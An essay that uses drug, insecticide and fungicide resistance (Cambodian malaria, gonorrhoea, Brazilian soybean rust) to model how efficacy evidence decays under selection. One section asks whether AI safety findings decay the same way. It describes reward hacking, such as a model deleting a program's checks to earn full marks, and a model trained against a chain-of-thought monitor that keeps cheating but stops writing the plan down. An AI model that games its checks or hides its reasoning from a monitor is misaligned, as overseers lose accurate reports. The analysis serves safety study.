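# Antimicrobial and Pesticide Resistance as a Model for How Efficacy Evidence Decays, and Whether AI Safety Findings Decay the Same Way

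## What it means for efficacy evidence to decay under selection

Between October 2001 and February 2002, doctors in two remote districts of Cambodia gave 106 malaria patients a new combination of two drugs, dihydroartemisinin and piperaquine. *Efficacy and Safety of Dihydroartemisinin-Piperaquine (Artekin) in Cambodian Children and Adults* (Denis, Davis and colleagues, 2002) reports a 28-day cure rate of 96.9%. About a decade later, 107 patients took the same combination in Anlong Veng, one of those districts, and the infection came back in an estimated 54% of them within 42 days, according to *Dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine failure associated with a triple mutant including kelch13 C580Y in Cambodia* (Spring, Lin and colleagues, 2015). The parasites had changed between the two studies, so the later failures were not the fault of the drug or the first trial.

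The first trial produced efficacy evidence, meaning data showing that a treatment, test or safeguard does its intended job in a stated population. The population matters because a cure rate describes how a drug performs against a particular set of parasites. Wide use of the drug changes that set, since the parasites it kills leave no descendants and the few that survive do. Biologists call this selection, a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some variants survive more often, or earn more reward, than others. Resistance is a heritable ability to survive a dose that used to kill or stop the organism. Selection-driven decay occurs when the use of a treatment or test makes the evidence about it go out of date.

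Doctors and farmers have struggled with this kind of decay for generations. AI developers may face it too if they train a system against the same tests they use to judge its safety, though whether they do face it is disputed.

Trials a decade apart can differ in more than their parasites, but neither longer follow-up nor a weaker dose explains the later failures in Cambodia. Spring and colleagues followed patients for 42 days rather than 28, which gives an infection longer to return. But Janssens, van Herp and colleagues (2007), in *A randomized open study to assess the efficacy and tolerability of dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine*, found 97.5% of Cambodian patients cured after 63 days. Adults in the 2001–02 trial received on average 52.9 mg of piperaquine and 6.6 mg of dihydroartemisinin per kilogram of body weight. Van der Pluijm, Imwong and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine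 treatment failure in Plasmodium falciparum malaria*, aimed for 54 mg and 12 mg per kilogram in adults at sites in Cambodia, Thailand and Vietnam. Staff watched patients swallow the pills, yet the treatment worked in only 61.3% of patients at day 28 and half at day 42.

The same team measured how much piperaquine patients had in their blood a week after treatment. That level predicts who will relapse where parasites are sensitive to the drug, but in this study the parasites' genes predicted relapse and the drug level did not. Parasites with the main resistance markers for both drugs made up 43% of infections in western Cambodia in 2011–13 and appeared at none of the other sites. By 2015–18 they made up 73% of infections across all the sites. *Triple therapy with artemether–lumefantrine plus amodiaquine versus artemether–lumefantrine alone*, a later trial report, attributes their spread to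 the wide deployment of the two-drug combination.

That was probably only part of the cause. Cambodia had treated malaria with a related combination, artesunate and mefloquine, since 2000, and health workers in the west saw infections recurring within a few years. According to *Prevalence of K13 mutation and Day-3 positive parasitaemia*, Cambodia added dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine to its national guidelines only in 2010 and deployed it countrywide in 2012. Some of the parasites exposed to the new combination had therefore already survived artesunate, a close chemical relative of dihydroartemisinin. Resistance to one treatment that also protects against others never used is called cross-resistance, and because of it, evidence about a drug can start to decay before anyone prescribes the drug.

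Malaria is not the only example. Onofrio and MacLennan (2026) note in *Neisseria gonorrhoeae* that gonorrhoea has rapidly become resistant to several classes of drug. Houseflies became resistant to the insecticide DDT within a few years of its introduction. *Introduction to Resistance*, a guide from the pesticide industry's Insecticide Resistance Action Committee (IRAC), reports that they were resistant by 1947. IRAC defines resistance as a heritable change in a pest population that shows up as repeated failure of a product in the field when the user follows the label, so failures caused by incorrect spraying don't count.

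Laboratories measure resistance directly because waiting for treatments to fail is a slow and costly way to find it. For bacteria, the usual measure is the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest drug concentration that prevents visible growth in a laboratory test. In the common method, described in *The Minimum Inhibitory Concentration of Antibiotics* (Kowalska-Krochmal and Dudek-Wicher, 2021), a technician fills a row of small wells with broth, doubles the drug concentration from each well to the next, adds the same number of bacteria to each, and checks for visible growth after about a day.

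To judge whether a drug is likely to cure a patient, the laboratory compares the MIC with a breakpoint, the MIC at which it stops calling a microbe susceptible and starts calling it resistant. Some drugs also have a range between the two categories. *A fast impedance-based antimicrobial susceptibility test* gives the European breakpoints for meropenem, an antibiotic that hospitals use against serious infections. One large family of gut bacteria counts as susceptible at 2 mg per litre or below and resistant above 8, and a higher dose may be needed in between. Expert committees set breakpoints and revise them as microbes and dosing change. The European and American committees do not always agree, so the same MIC can count as susceptible in one country and resistant in another. A rising share of "resistant" samples may therefore reflect only a revised breakpoint, without the rise in MIC that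 would mean the microbes had changed.

### Other reasons a finding stops holding

Plenty of findings fail without any selection, and counting those failures as decay would make the comparison with AI look stronger than it is.

Some findings were wrong from the start. In March 2020, a study of 36 patients suggested that hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial, could treat COVID-19. That same year, a reviewer writing in the same journal found that the results justified no conclusion at all (Retraction Watch, 2020), and the journal retracted the study in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The evidence did not decay, since the study never showed that the drug worked and the virus did not evolve resistance to it.

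In other cases the finding was right but the setting changed. Trials in the 1980s showed that beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, saved many lives after a heart attack. *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* points out that doctors then had no routine way to reopen the blocked artery and no statins. The old trials also mixed patients whose hearts still pumped well with patients whose hearts did not. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, reviews trials that tested the drugs again under modern care. In the REDUCE-AMI trial, reported in 2024, beta-blockers did not reduce deaths or further heart attacks among patients with normal pumping function. Cardiologists still disagree about how much benefit remains, since a pooled analysis of Danish and Norwegian trials found a 15% reduction in a broader group of bad outcomes. Other treatments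 had already removed much of the danger that beta-blockers used to remove, and patients' hearts had not become resistant to the drugs.

Evidence can also stop applying because the thing tested has been replaced. If a manufacturer redesigns a car's frame but keeps the model name, the old crash test result is still true of the old car but is little help in judging the new one.

One way to tell these cases from selection-driven decay is to ask what would have happened if nobody had used the treatment. The hydroxychloroquine study would have been just as weak. Stents and statins would have reduced the benefit of beta-blockers even if no doctor had prescribed one since 1985, and the manufacturer would still have redesigned the car. In Cambodia, however, the parasites would have faced much less selection for resistance. Another sign of selection is that failures concentrate in particular heritable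 variants. In Anlong Veng, treatment was 5.4 times as likely to fail in patients whose parasites carried a certain set of three mutations as in other patients, a pattern that a badly run first trial would not produce.

### What selection needs

Efficacy evidence decays under selection only if the members of the population vary, the variation is heritable, and the variants survive the treatment at different rates. These three conditions go back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whose paper *The Units of Selection* (1970) called them the logical skeleton of Darwin's argument.

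Each condition is necessary. If every insect in a field were equally vulnerable to a spray, the spray could not select for resistance. If an insect survived only because it was sitting under a leaf, its offspring would be as vulnerable as the insects that died. And if a resistant insect survived no better than its neighbours, say because the dose killed both, resistance would not spread.

Lewontin's clearest example is a test-tube experiment without organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to copy RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical in the tube, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

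That mutant's resistance did not make it less fit, but resistance often carries a fitness cost, a disadvantage that resistant organisms suffer when the treatment is absent. Van der Pluijm and colleagues cite gene-editing experiments in which most of the mutations that protect malaria parasites from piperaquine also made the parasites less fit. When resistance has this effect, withdrawing the treatment can let susceptible organisms become more common again. Withdrawal can also change what selection favours. Cambodia fully abandoned dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine in 2017 and went back to artesunate and mefloquine, and a marker of mefloquine resistance then rose from under 1% of parasites to 7%, probably because of the switch.

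Lewontin pointed out that the three conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, and that cultural inheritance would serve as well as biological inheritance. This is why we can ask about selection in a machine. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples of populations that evolve without meeting the conditions and populations that meet them without evolving. It also reports the complaint that the conditions don't specify what counts as a population. This hardly matters for malaria, since everyone can agree that the parasites in a district are a population, but it is much less obvious what the population would be for an AI model.

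### Tests, monitors and training in AI

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which tunes the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Later they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a short program that checks the answer. Optimization pressure is how strongly and for how long training pushes a model towards higher scores.

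The algorithm uses only the score, which a model may be able to earn in more than one way. For example, a developer might ask a model to repair a faulty program and give full marks when the program passes its automatic checks. If one attempt fixes the fault and another deletes the checks, both earn full marks, so training makes both more likely. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

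Developers look for this and for worse behaviour in two main ways, safety tests and monitors. A safety test puts the model in prepared situations, such as a request for help with a weapon or a job in which cheating is easy, and measures how often it misbehaves. A monitor is a person, program or model that inspects an AI's reasoning, internal states or actions for misbehaviour, often during real work. Many monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer or action. If a model is going to delete the checks, its chain of thought may well contain the plan, and the monitor can flag it.

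The developer now has a model that misbehaves and a monitor that detects the misbehaviour. The monitor already turns behaviour into a number, which RL requires, and building a second monitor takes time and money. So the obvious fix is to continue training and subtract reward whenever the monitor raises a flag. The monitor then shapes the model as well as measuring it.

A model may stop being flagged because it has stopped cheating or because it still cheats but no longer writes the plan down, and its score is the same in both cases. A developer who treats a falling flag rate as proof of safety may be like a doctor in Anlong Veng in 2012 relying on the 2002 trial. The usual precaution is a held-out test, whose results the developer never uses to train the model being tested. The crash-test problem is also acute in AI because developers replace their models so often. An old safety result may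 fail to carry over simply because it describes a different model, which alone is not evidence of selection.

The dispute is over whether training an AI model against a safety test or monitor undermines the evidence that test or monitor provides, as treating patients undermined the evidence for dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine. Some argue that it does, because training favours whatever misbehaviour the test fails to catch, just as a drug favours the parasites it fails to kill. Others hold that the analogy fails, because a model is not a population of organisms competing to survive and its developers control its training in a way that no doctor controls a parasite. A third view is that a test loses its value if developers feed its results back into training, but not if they only read them.

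## How fast selection erodes efficacy: the arithmetic

In Spiegelman's test tube, the mutant RNA doubled about twice as fast as ordinary RNA when the inhibiting chemical was present. At the speeds he measured, the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA doubles about every 3.9 minutes. If a tube starts with one mutant molecule for every thousand ordinary ones, the two are roughly equal in number after ten doublings, or 39 minutes. After half that time, mutants make up about 3% of the RNA.

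The standard model of resistance is the same calculation. Let R and S be the numbers of resistant and susceptible organisms, and let them grow under treatment at constant rates r_R and r_S. After time t:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(r_R × t) and S(t) = S(0) × e^(r_S × t)

Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of resistant to susceptible organisms, which is the starting ratio multiplied by e^(st). Here s = r_R − r_S, the growth advantage of resistant organisms under treatment. If p is the resistant share of the population, the ratio is p/(1 − p), which statisticians call the odds. Taking natural logarithms gives:

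ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + st

where p₀ is the resistant share at the start. The log-odds of resistance therefore rise in a straight line with slope s. The size of the population has dropped out, so it makes no difference whether the treatment shrinks the population or only slows its growth. Nor does the derivation depend on biology: it holds for any two variants that multiply at different constant rates, including behaviours in an AI model if training multiplies them in that way.

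The share p follows an S-shaped curve. *Antifungal alternation can be beneficial for durability*, a laboratory study of fungicides, divides the curve into an emergence phase below 15%, a selection phase from 15% to 90%, and established resistance above that. If s is constant, p takes about a third longer to climb from 0.1% to 15% than from 15% to 90%.

### From resistant share to efficacy

Doctors and farmers care about cures and healthy crops, not log-odds. If a treatment works in a share E_S of cases that susceptible organisms cause, and in a smaller share E_R of cases that resistant organisms cause, its average efficacy is:

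E = (1 − p)E_S + pE_R

A hypothetical drug cures 90% of susceptible infections and 10% of resistant ones. When doctors start to use it, one infection in a thousand is resistant. If s is 0.8 a year, the odds of resistance multiply by about 2.2 each year.

| Year | Log-odds | Resistant share | Average efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 3 | −4.5 | 1.1% | 89% |
| 5 | −2.9 | 5.2% | 86% |
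| 6 | −2.1 | 11% | 81% |
| 8 | −0.5 | 38% | 60% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 75% | 30% |

Efficacy falls by four points in the first five years and by 56 in the next five, although the log-odds of resistance rise by the same amount in both periods. Resistant infections reach half the total after 8.6 years. More than half of the rise in log-odds up to that point happens before efficacy drops below 85%.

A trial would probably miss the early loss. With 106 patients, the size of the first Cambodian malaria trial, a 90% cure rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall between year 0 and year 5, researchers would need about a thousand patients in each of those years. Testing the organisms for resistance takes far fewer samples. A laboratory that tests 200 would most likely find no resistant ones in year 0 and about ten in year 5.

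In this example, measuring resistance directly gives laboratories several years' more warning than a trial. The drop to 81% by year 6 might be large enough to worry someone, but efficacy reaches 60% only two years later. Direct measurement can also miss resistance when it is rare, since 200 samples will seldom reveal a resistant share of 0.1%.

### Estimating s from French gonorrhoea

The fluoroquinolone antibiotic ciprofloxacin used to be a first-line treatment for gonorrhoea in France. Laboratories there found no resistant strains until 1997, according to *Bacterial resistance to antimicrobial agents*, a review of French data. Falchi, Lasserre and colleagues (2011), in *A survey of primary care physician practices in antibiotic prescribing*, put the resistant share at 0.7% in 1998 and 43% in 2006. The log-odds of resistance therefore rose by 4.67 in eight years, from −4.95 to −0.28. That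 is a slope of about 0.58 a year, at which the odds double every 14 months.

Any two points lie on a straight line, so this estimate cannot test the model. *Les infections à Neisseria gonorrhoeae en France en 2006* (Gallay, Bouyssou-Michel and colleagues, 2008) provides the data from the years in between that a test needs. The resistant share was 2.0% in 1998–2000, 9.7% in 2001–03, 31% in 2004–05 and 43.2% in 2006. The slope between the midpoints of successive periods was 0.55 a year, then 0.57, then 0.35.

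The first two slopes fit a straight line well. The later slowdown may reflect a change in treatment, since the French medicines agency advised doctors in 2005 to stop using ciprofloxacin as a first choice. But sampling error could account for almost all of it, and many doctors did not follow the advice. Falchi and colleagues described a typical case to general practitioners in 2008, and 21% of the 327 who completed the questionnaire still chose ciprofloxacin.

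The two-point slope also depends heavily on its first point. The national reference laboratory tested 558 isolates (bacteria grown from patients' samples) in 1998–2000, or fewer than 200 a year, so 0.7% is only one or two resistant isolates. If the true share in 1998 was 1.4%, the slope is 0.50.

The choice of breakpoint can change the measured resistance rate by more than that. *Les infections à gonocoque en 2001 et 2002* (Institut de veille sanitaire, 2004) reports that 16.9% of 278 isolates were resistant by the French breakpoint, while 7.6% of the same isolates were resistant by the international one. On the log-odds scale, that gap equals about a year and a half of growth at the French rate.

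The national resistance figure also depends on which patients are sampled. In 2006, 62% of rectal isolates were resistant, compared with 30% of cervical ones. Laboratories forwarded 91% of their rectal isolates for testing but only 43% of their cervical ones, so the national figure overrepresents the patients whose isolates are most often resistant. If doctors changed whom they tested, the figure would change even if the bacteria stayed the same.

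Imported strains are harder to correct for. In the model, the whole rise comes from resistant bacteria outgrowing susceptible ones inside France, but travellers also bring resistant bacteria home. The review *Global Fluoroquinolone Resistance Epidemiology and Implictions for Clinical Use* attributes the spread of resistant gonorrhoea to repeated importation of a few strains into sexual networks, rather than to new strains produced by local drug use. In Norway, according to *The epidemiology of gonorrhoea in Norway, 1993–2007*, laboratories found resistance mainly in patients infected in Asia, among whom it rose from 8% in 1998 to 81% in 2007.

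A small extension of the model shows how much this could distort the slope. If imports replace a fraction m of domestic infections each year, and a share q of the imports is resistant, the log-odds rise at this rate:

s + m(q − p)/(p(1 − p))

Suppose imported cases make up 1% of infections each year, and half of those cases are resistant. When 1% of domestic infections are resistant, imports add about 0.5 a year to the slope, nearly as much as the entire French estimate, but they add only about 0.01 when 30% are resistant. A small number of imported infections can therefore look like strong selection early in a series and have little effect later.

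The French slope held steady from 1998–2000 to 2004–05, which is weak evidence that imports were not driving most of the rise. It is weak because resistance was also rising abroad and the French network did not record where patients caught the infection. Even an imported strain needs some advantage to spread once it arrives. The slope of 0.58 is best read as the speed at which resistance grew in France, perhaps partly because of selection elsewhere.

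### What changes s

The growth advantage is not a fixed property of an organism. It depends first on how much of the population meets the treatment. Suppose treatment gives resistant organisms an advantage b wherever people use it, resistance carries a fitness cost c everywhere, and people treat a fraction f of the population. If the organisms mix freely:

s = fb − c

The s of 0.8 in the worked example could come from b = 1.2 and c = 0.4 with everyone treated. If doctors treated two-thirds of cases, s would halve to 0.4, and resistant infections would take 17 years rather than 8.6 to reach half the total. If they treated one-third, s would be zero, and below that resistance would decline. The untreated part of the population is a refuge, where susceptible organisms keep reproducing and resistance is only a disadvantage. A refuge slows resistance only if its organisms mix with those in the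 treated part. In an isolated hospital where every patient gets the drug, f is 100% whatever the national average is.

*Estimating the fitness cost and benefit of cefixime resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae* (Whittles, White and Didelot, 2017) quantifies both. England recommended the antibiotic cefixime for gonorrhoea from 2005. Among men who have sex with men, resistance peaked at 33% in 2010. New guidelines replaced the drug in 2011, and by 2014 resistance in this group was below 1%. The log-odds of resistance fell by at least 0.97 a year, faster than ciprofloxacin resistance had risen in France.

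In their model, men catch either a susceptible or a resistant strain. Some develop symptoms and seek treatment, while others carry the infection without knowing it. Carriers clear the resistant strain sooner, which puts it at a disadvantage. But cefixime often fails against it, and a man whose treatment fails becomes a carrier, which gives the strain an advantage. The researchers fitted the model to the diagnoses and resistant cases of 2008 to 2014, and estimated that carriers cleared the resistant strain 1.8 times as fast (95% credible interval 1.4 to 2.4) and that cefixime failed against it in 83% of cases (53% to 99%).

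These values determine how many people one case would infect in a population free of gonorrhoea. That number was 1.19 for the susceptible strain. For the resistant strain, it was 0.73 if doctors prescribed no cefixime and 1.61 if they prescribed only cefixime. The resistant strain could persist once doctors treated more than 31% of cases with cefixime, because its number then exceeded 1. But it gained on the susceptible strain only once they treated more than 55%, the point at which s changes from negative to positive. In 2008, doctors treated 70% of cases with cefixime.

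The 55% comes from a short formula:

threshold = (1 − ψ)(α − 1)/(φψ)

Here ψ is the share of infections that cause symptoms (63%), α is how many times faster carriers clear the resistant strain than the susceptible one, and φ is the failure rate of cefixime against the resistant strain. The numerator reflects the disadvantage of resistance in infections without symptoms, and the denominator reflects its advantage in infections that doctors treat. A larger share of infections without symptoms therefore raises the threshold, because these infections act as the refuge. Whittles and colleagues estimated that 37% of infections had no symptoms and went untreated, and that these caused 89% of onward transmission.

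The researchers held back the data for 2015 to check their model, which predicted 4 resistant cases in the surveillance sample, with a range of 0 to 13. The actual number was 10. The failure rate of 83% is less certain. A study in Toronto found that cefixime failed in only 7 of 28 patients (25%) with similarly resistant infections, though it may have counted some failures as new infections.

If cefixime cures every susceptible infection, the averaging formula gives an efficacy of 73% at the 2010 peak with the English failure rate and 92% with the Toronto rate. Even if a laboratory measures p perfectly, doctors can still be unsure how well the drug works, because estimating E_R requires separate evidence.

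Whittles and colleagues concluded that doctors could again treat up to a quarter of cases with cefixime without setting off another resistant epidemic. That depends on the fitness cost of resistance staying high, and further mutations can reduce it. Some resistance reduces bacterial fitness less from the start. England replaced ciprofloxacin as its recommended gonorrhoea treatment in 2005, yet 39% of tested gonorrhoea was still resistant to it in 2015.

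The difference between two strains' growth rates, s, depends on the fungicide dose. *Modelling Resistance Management Benefits of Incomplete Cross‐Resistance* (Corkley, Paveley and colleagues, 2026) models a fungus that attacks wheat. It gives a strain's growth rate under a single fungicide as r₀/(1 + BD), where r₀ is the growth rate without fungicide, D is the dose and B is the strain's sensitivity. The model leaves out fitness costs, so without fungicide the strains grow equally fast and s is zero.

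If r₀ is 1, the susceptible strain has a sensitivity of 10, and the resistant strain has a sensitivity of 1, then s is 0.41 at a dose of 0.1. It peaks at 0.52 near a dose of 0.3, then falls back to 0.41 at a dose of 1, because a high dose also slows the resistant strain. This fall requires partial resistance, since s keeps rising with the dose if the fungicide has no effect on the resistant strain.

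Selection depends on how long the fungicide is present as well as on its dose. The change in log-odds over a season is the sum of the daily gaps between the two growth rates, so a fading residue can keep selecting for resistance after it is too weak to control the disease well. Taylor and Cunniffe (2023), in *Modelling quantitative fungicide resistance and breakdown of resistant cultivars*, fitted a model of the same wheat disease to field trials in Britain and Denmark. They found that more sprays a year meant stronger selection. Better control could make up for this over a short period, but over a longer one fewer sprays gave higher yields.

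The supply of new mutations mainly affects when the line starts, not how steeply it rises. A starting share ten times smaller delays every later stage by ln(10)/s, or 2.9 years in the worked example. But the equation describes the very beginning poorly, because it treats organisms as a continuous quantity. The first resistant spore may land on bare soil and die, however large its advantage. *The Emergence of Resistance to Fungicides* points out that nearly all earlier models left out this kind of chance. A larger population usually shortens the wait, since it produces more mutants that could survive and spread.

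Using a single p also assumes that organisms are either resistant or not, but resistance to many fungicides builds up through a series of small genetic changes. Taylor and Cunniffe therefore place each strain on a scale from 0 to 1. The log of the ratio between any two strains still follows a straight line while their growth rates stay constant, but no single slope describes the whole population. Corkley and colleagues instead track the average growth rate of the whole fungal population, which is closer to what a farmer sees. The sign of s can also depend on the product. One mutation in the wheat fungus makes it less sensitive to tebuconazole but more sensitive to prochloraz, although both fungicides attack the same enzyme.

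### Where the averaging formula fails

The formula for E treats every case as either a susceptible infection or a resistant one. This is reasonable for gonorrhoea, where few patients carry both kinds of strain at once, but not for a plant infected by many spores. If a fraction p of spores is resistant and n spores infect a plant, the chance that at least one is resistant is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When 1% of spores are resistant and 100 spores infect the plant, that chance is 63%.

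The survivors then multiply. For example, a fungus might start on 1% of a leaf's surface and be able to multiply 100,000-fold in a season with unlimited space. A fungicide stops the susceptible strain completely and has no effect on the resistant one, which makes up 1% of the fungus. The resistant strain starts on 0.01% of the surface, but it could cover the leaf ten times over. By the end of the season the sprayed leaf is almost as diseased as an unsprayed one, so the fungicide's efficacy is close to zero rather than the 99% given by the averaging formula.

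The formula breaks here because the leaf is limited in size. With unlimited leaf, the unsprayed plant would end up with a hundred times as much fungus as the sprayed one, and 99% would be correct. *Determining frequencies of fungicide resistance in Leptosphaeria maculans* (McCallum, Idnurm and colleagues, 2026) found in glasshouse experiments on blackleg, a disease of canola, that a fungicide lost control once somewhere between 1% and 10% of the fungus was resistant. With the efficacies from the worked example, the formula would still give 82% to 89% at those frequencies.

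Much the same can happen inside one patient. Someone who carries a billion bacteria, one in a hundred million of them resistant, starts treatment with ten that the drug cannot kill. The immune system may remove those ten, and the patient then recovers. Otherwise, they can multiply and replace the bacteria that the drug killed. The infection then comes back resistant, even though a laboratory test on the first day would have classed it as susceptible. This selection takes place within a single treatment, and an annual survey would miss it unless the patient gave another sample or infected someone else.

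## What field data show about drugs and fungicides losing efficacy

A fungicide may fail in the field because the fungus is resistant, because it rained all summer, because the farmer sprayed a week late, or because the product was counterfeit. Researchers have to rule out the other causes before they can attribute the failure to selection for resistance, and some field records allow this much better than others.

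An unsprayed plot in the same field controls for most effects of the weather, because the same rain falls on both plots. If trained staff spray a product of known origin at the label dose, bad spraying and counterfeits are also unlikely to explain a loss of efficacy. Laboratories can also test the organism against a pure chemical. Weather and counterfeits don't affect that test, but it doesn't show how often the treatment fails in practice.

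Even then, resistant organisms may have become common because they arrived from elsewhere, not because local use favoured them. To help tell which happened, researchers can look at the timing, at places that never used the treatment, and at records of what happened after people stopped using it.

### Gonorrhoea since the 1930s

The gonorrhoea bacterium has developed resistance to every major drug used against it, as Wi notes in *Antimicrobial resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae*. The table draws on Onofrio and MacLennan; Whittles, White and colleagues' *Epidemiological Trends of Antibiotic Resistant Gonorrhoea in the United Kingdom* (2018); and, for American guidelines, Jefferson, Smith and colleagues' *Sexually Transmitted Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (2021).

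| Drug | Used against gonorrhoea from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphonamides | mid-1930s | Many samples were resistant by 1944 |
| Penicillin | 1943 | A strain that destroys the drug appeared in Liverpool in 1976 |
| Spectinomycin | 1960s | Resistance emerged quickly after US forces in South Korea made it their first choice in 1981 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 1980s | Treatment failed in London in 1990; the UK dropped the drug in 2005 and the US in 2007 |
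| Cefixime | 2005 (UK guidelines) | The UK dropped it in 2011 and the US in 2012 |
| Ceftriaxone plus azithromycin | 2011 (UK guidelines) | The first recorded failure came in 2014; the UK and US now recommend a higher dose of ceftriaxone alone |

Doctors often raised the dose before they gave up on a drug. The London failure was at 250 mg of ciprofloxacin, so the recommended dose rose to 500 mg, and within five years doctors in Japan were reporting failures at that dose too. Raising the dose can therefore keep the cure rate steady for a while as the bacteria become harder to kill.

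The UK has an unusually good record of resistance in gonorrhoea because a surveillance programme has tested samples from England and Wales every year since 2000. That year, doctors treated 80% of cases with ciprofloxacin or the closely related ofloxacin, and the programme classed 2% of samples as resistant to ciprofloxacin. By 2005, when the UK stopped recommending ciprofloxacin, 22% of samples were resistant.

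However, those two percentages use different breakpoints. In 2000, the programme counted a sample as resistant if its MIC was at least 1 mg per litre. Whittles and colleagues apply the current breakpoint, 0.125 mg per litre, to the later years. By that standard, just under 5% of the samples from 2000 were resistant. The resistant share therefore grew less than fivefold in five years, not elevenfold, and its log-odds rose by about 0.34 a year rather than 0.53. Resistance did spread quickly, but the change in breakpoint accounts for about a third of the apparent speed.

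A change of laboratory materials can distort resistance trends even more. Recorded tetracycline resistance peaked at 83% in 2014 and dropped suddenly in 2015 because the programme had switched to a different medium for growing the bacteria, not because resistance had actually declined.

Resistance rose faster in Shanghai than in the UK. In *Twenty-five-year changing pattern of gonococcal antimicrobial susceptibility in Shanghai*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2014) report that 16.5% of gonococcal samples were resistant to ciprofloxacin in 1996 and over 85% in 1999, using a breakpoint of 1 mg per litre throughout. The log-odds of resistance rose by about 1.1 a year over those three years, more than three times the UK's corrected rate of 0.34. From 2000 to 2013, the resistant share stayed between 88% and 100%.

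The paper's discussion section dates the rise earlier, from 15% in 1993 to over 80% in 1997. But the 15% is a figure for all of China, and the paper's introduction dates it to 1996. Whichever date is right, ciprofloxacin stayed in China's treatment guidelines until 2007, long after it had stopped working for most patients in Shanghai.

Counterfeit pills can't explain these results, because the Shanghai laboratory got its test drugs from the national surveillance centre or a chemical supplier. It also checked its method on reference strains from the World Health Organization (WHO). The sampling is weaker, since all the samples came from one clinic, covered about 2% of the city's reported cases in 2012, and came only from men from 2001 on. Percentages from such a sample could easily be off by several points, but it is hard to see how sampling could account for the difference between 17% and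 85%.

More importantly, the researchers did not identify the strains, so they can't say whether many local strains became resistant or a few resistant ones spread through the city. Spread by a few strains would still be selection if ciprofloxacin helped them by killing their competitors.

Heavy use does not always produce such a rise. Shanghai's doctors have used ceftriaxone since 2000, yet the share of samples with an MIC of 0.125 mg per litre or more fluctuated between 5% and 20% without a steady trend. Some of this variation may be measurement error, because the test can be off by one doubling of the concentration, and 39% of samples in 2013 were exactly one doubling below the breakpoint.

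UK surveillance found only 17 cases of ceftriaxone resistance between 2005 and 2013, but the bacteria were becoming much less susceptible while staying below the resistance breakpoint. In 2003, more than 75% of samples had an MIC of 0.002 mg per litre or less, and by 2016 fewer than 5% did. Ceftriaxone still cured nearly everyone, but its safety margin had shrunk, and a count of resistant samples would have shown almost none of this change.

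Medical Daily's *The Antibiotic Last Line of Defense Against Gonorrhea Just Lost More Ground* (2026) reports that ceftriaxone resistance in WHO surveillance data rose more than sixfold between 2022 and 2024. According to Agencia SINC's *Aumentan en Europa los casos de gonorrea resistente a los antibióticos*, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control has warned that ceftriaxone-resistant infections have been rising across Europe since 2022, though it considers the risk to the general population low.

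Travel histories help to show where the resistant strains are spreading. Herriman's *Denmark* (2026) describes three resistant cases found in that country in 2025 and January 2026. All three patients caught the infection in Southeast Asia, and the authorities detected no further spread. StudyFinds' *Drug-Resistant Gonorrhea Spreading Inside Europe, Health Officials Warn* (2026) reports clusters of cases in France and Britain, and says that some patients in Europe had never travelled abroad. European prescribing now gives these strains an advantage over the strains that ceftriaxone kills, though it may not have produced them.

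Two new oral drugs, zoliflodacin and gepotidacin, work against strains that resist the older ones. They bind to the same two bacterial enzymes as ciprofloxacin but at different sites, so bacteria that resist ciprofloxacin are not necessarily resistant to them. The evidence for both drugs is recent and comes from bacteria that have had little exposure to either.

Withdrawing a drug is the closest thing to an experiment in this record. The fall in cefixime resistance after 2011 is good evidence that prescriptions had been sustaining it. Ciprofloxacin resistance did not fall after 2005, but ciprofloxacin use may still have contributed to it, since some resistance barely reduces bacteria's fitness and can persist without the drug.

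### Soybean rust in Brazil

The gonorrhoea surveys measure resistance in the bacteria but not whether treatment cures patients. Brazil's soybean trials measure how well fungicides work each season, while other studies measure resistance in the fungus.

Soybean rust, a fungal disease that makes plants lose their leaves early, was first reported in Brazil in 2001. Most commercial soybean varieties are susceptible, so farmers rely on fungicides. In *Meta-Analytic Modeling of the Decline in Performance of Fungicides*, Dalla Lana, Paul and colleagues combined 250 trials from 12 states over ten seasons, 2004–05 to 2013–14. The trials followed much the same plan. Staff sowed a susceptible variety, left some plots unsprayed, and sprayed the others at the label rate, usually twice. Late in the season, experienced assessors estimated how much of the leaf area was diseased or lost.

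A fungicide's control is the percentage by which it reduces disease compared with the unsprayed plots in the same trial. For tebuconazole, a cheap and heavily used fungicide, control fell from 78% in the first season to 18% in the last. The yield gain from spraying it fell from 54% to 8%. (The paper's abstract puts the final level of control at 54%, but it has swapped two numbers. The results text and the regression tables both support 18%.)

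Barro, Alves and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of dual and triple fungicide premixes for managing soybean rust*, analysed a second set of 177 trials from the 2014–15 to 2019–20 seasons. They found that control declined significantly for two of the eight mixtures. The table gives estimates from both sets, based on trend lines fitted across all the trials of each product.

| Fungicide | Seasons | Control in first season | Control in last season |
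|---|---|---|---|
| Tebuconazole | 2004–05 to 2013–14 | 78% | 18% |
| Azoxystrobin + cyproconazole | 2004–05 to 2013–14 | 88% | 62% |
| Trifloxystrobin + prothioconazole | 2008–09 to 2013–14 | 80% | 77% |
| Azoxystrobin + benzovindiflupyr | 2014–15 to 2019–20 | 84% | 48% |
| Picoxystrobin + benzovindiflupyr | 2016–17 to 2019–20 | 79% | 63% |
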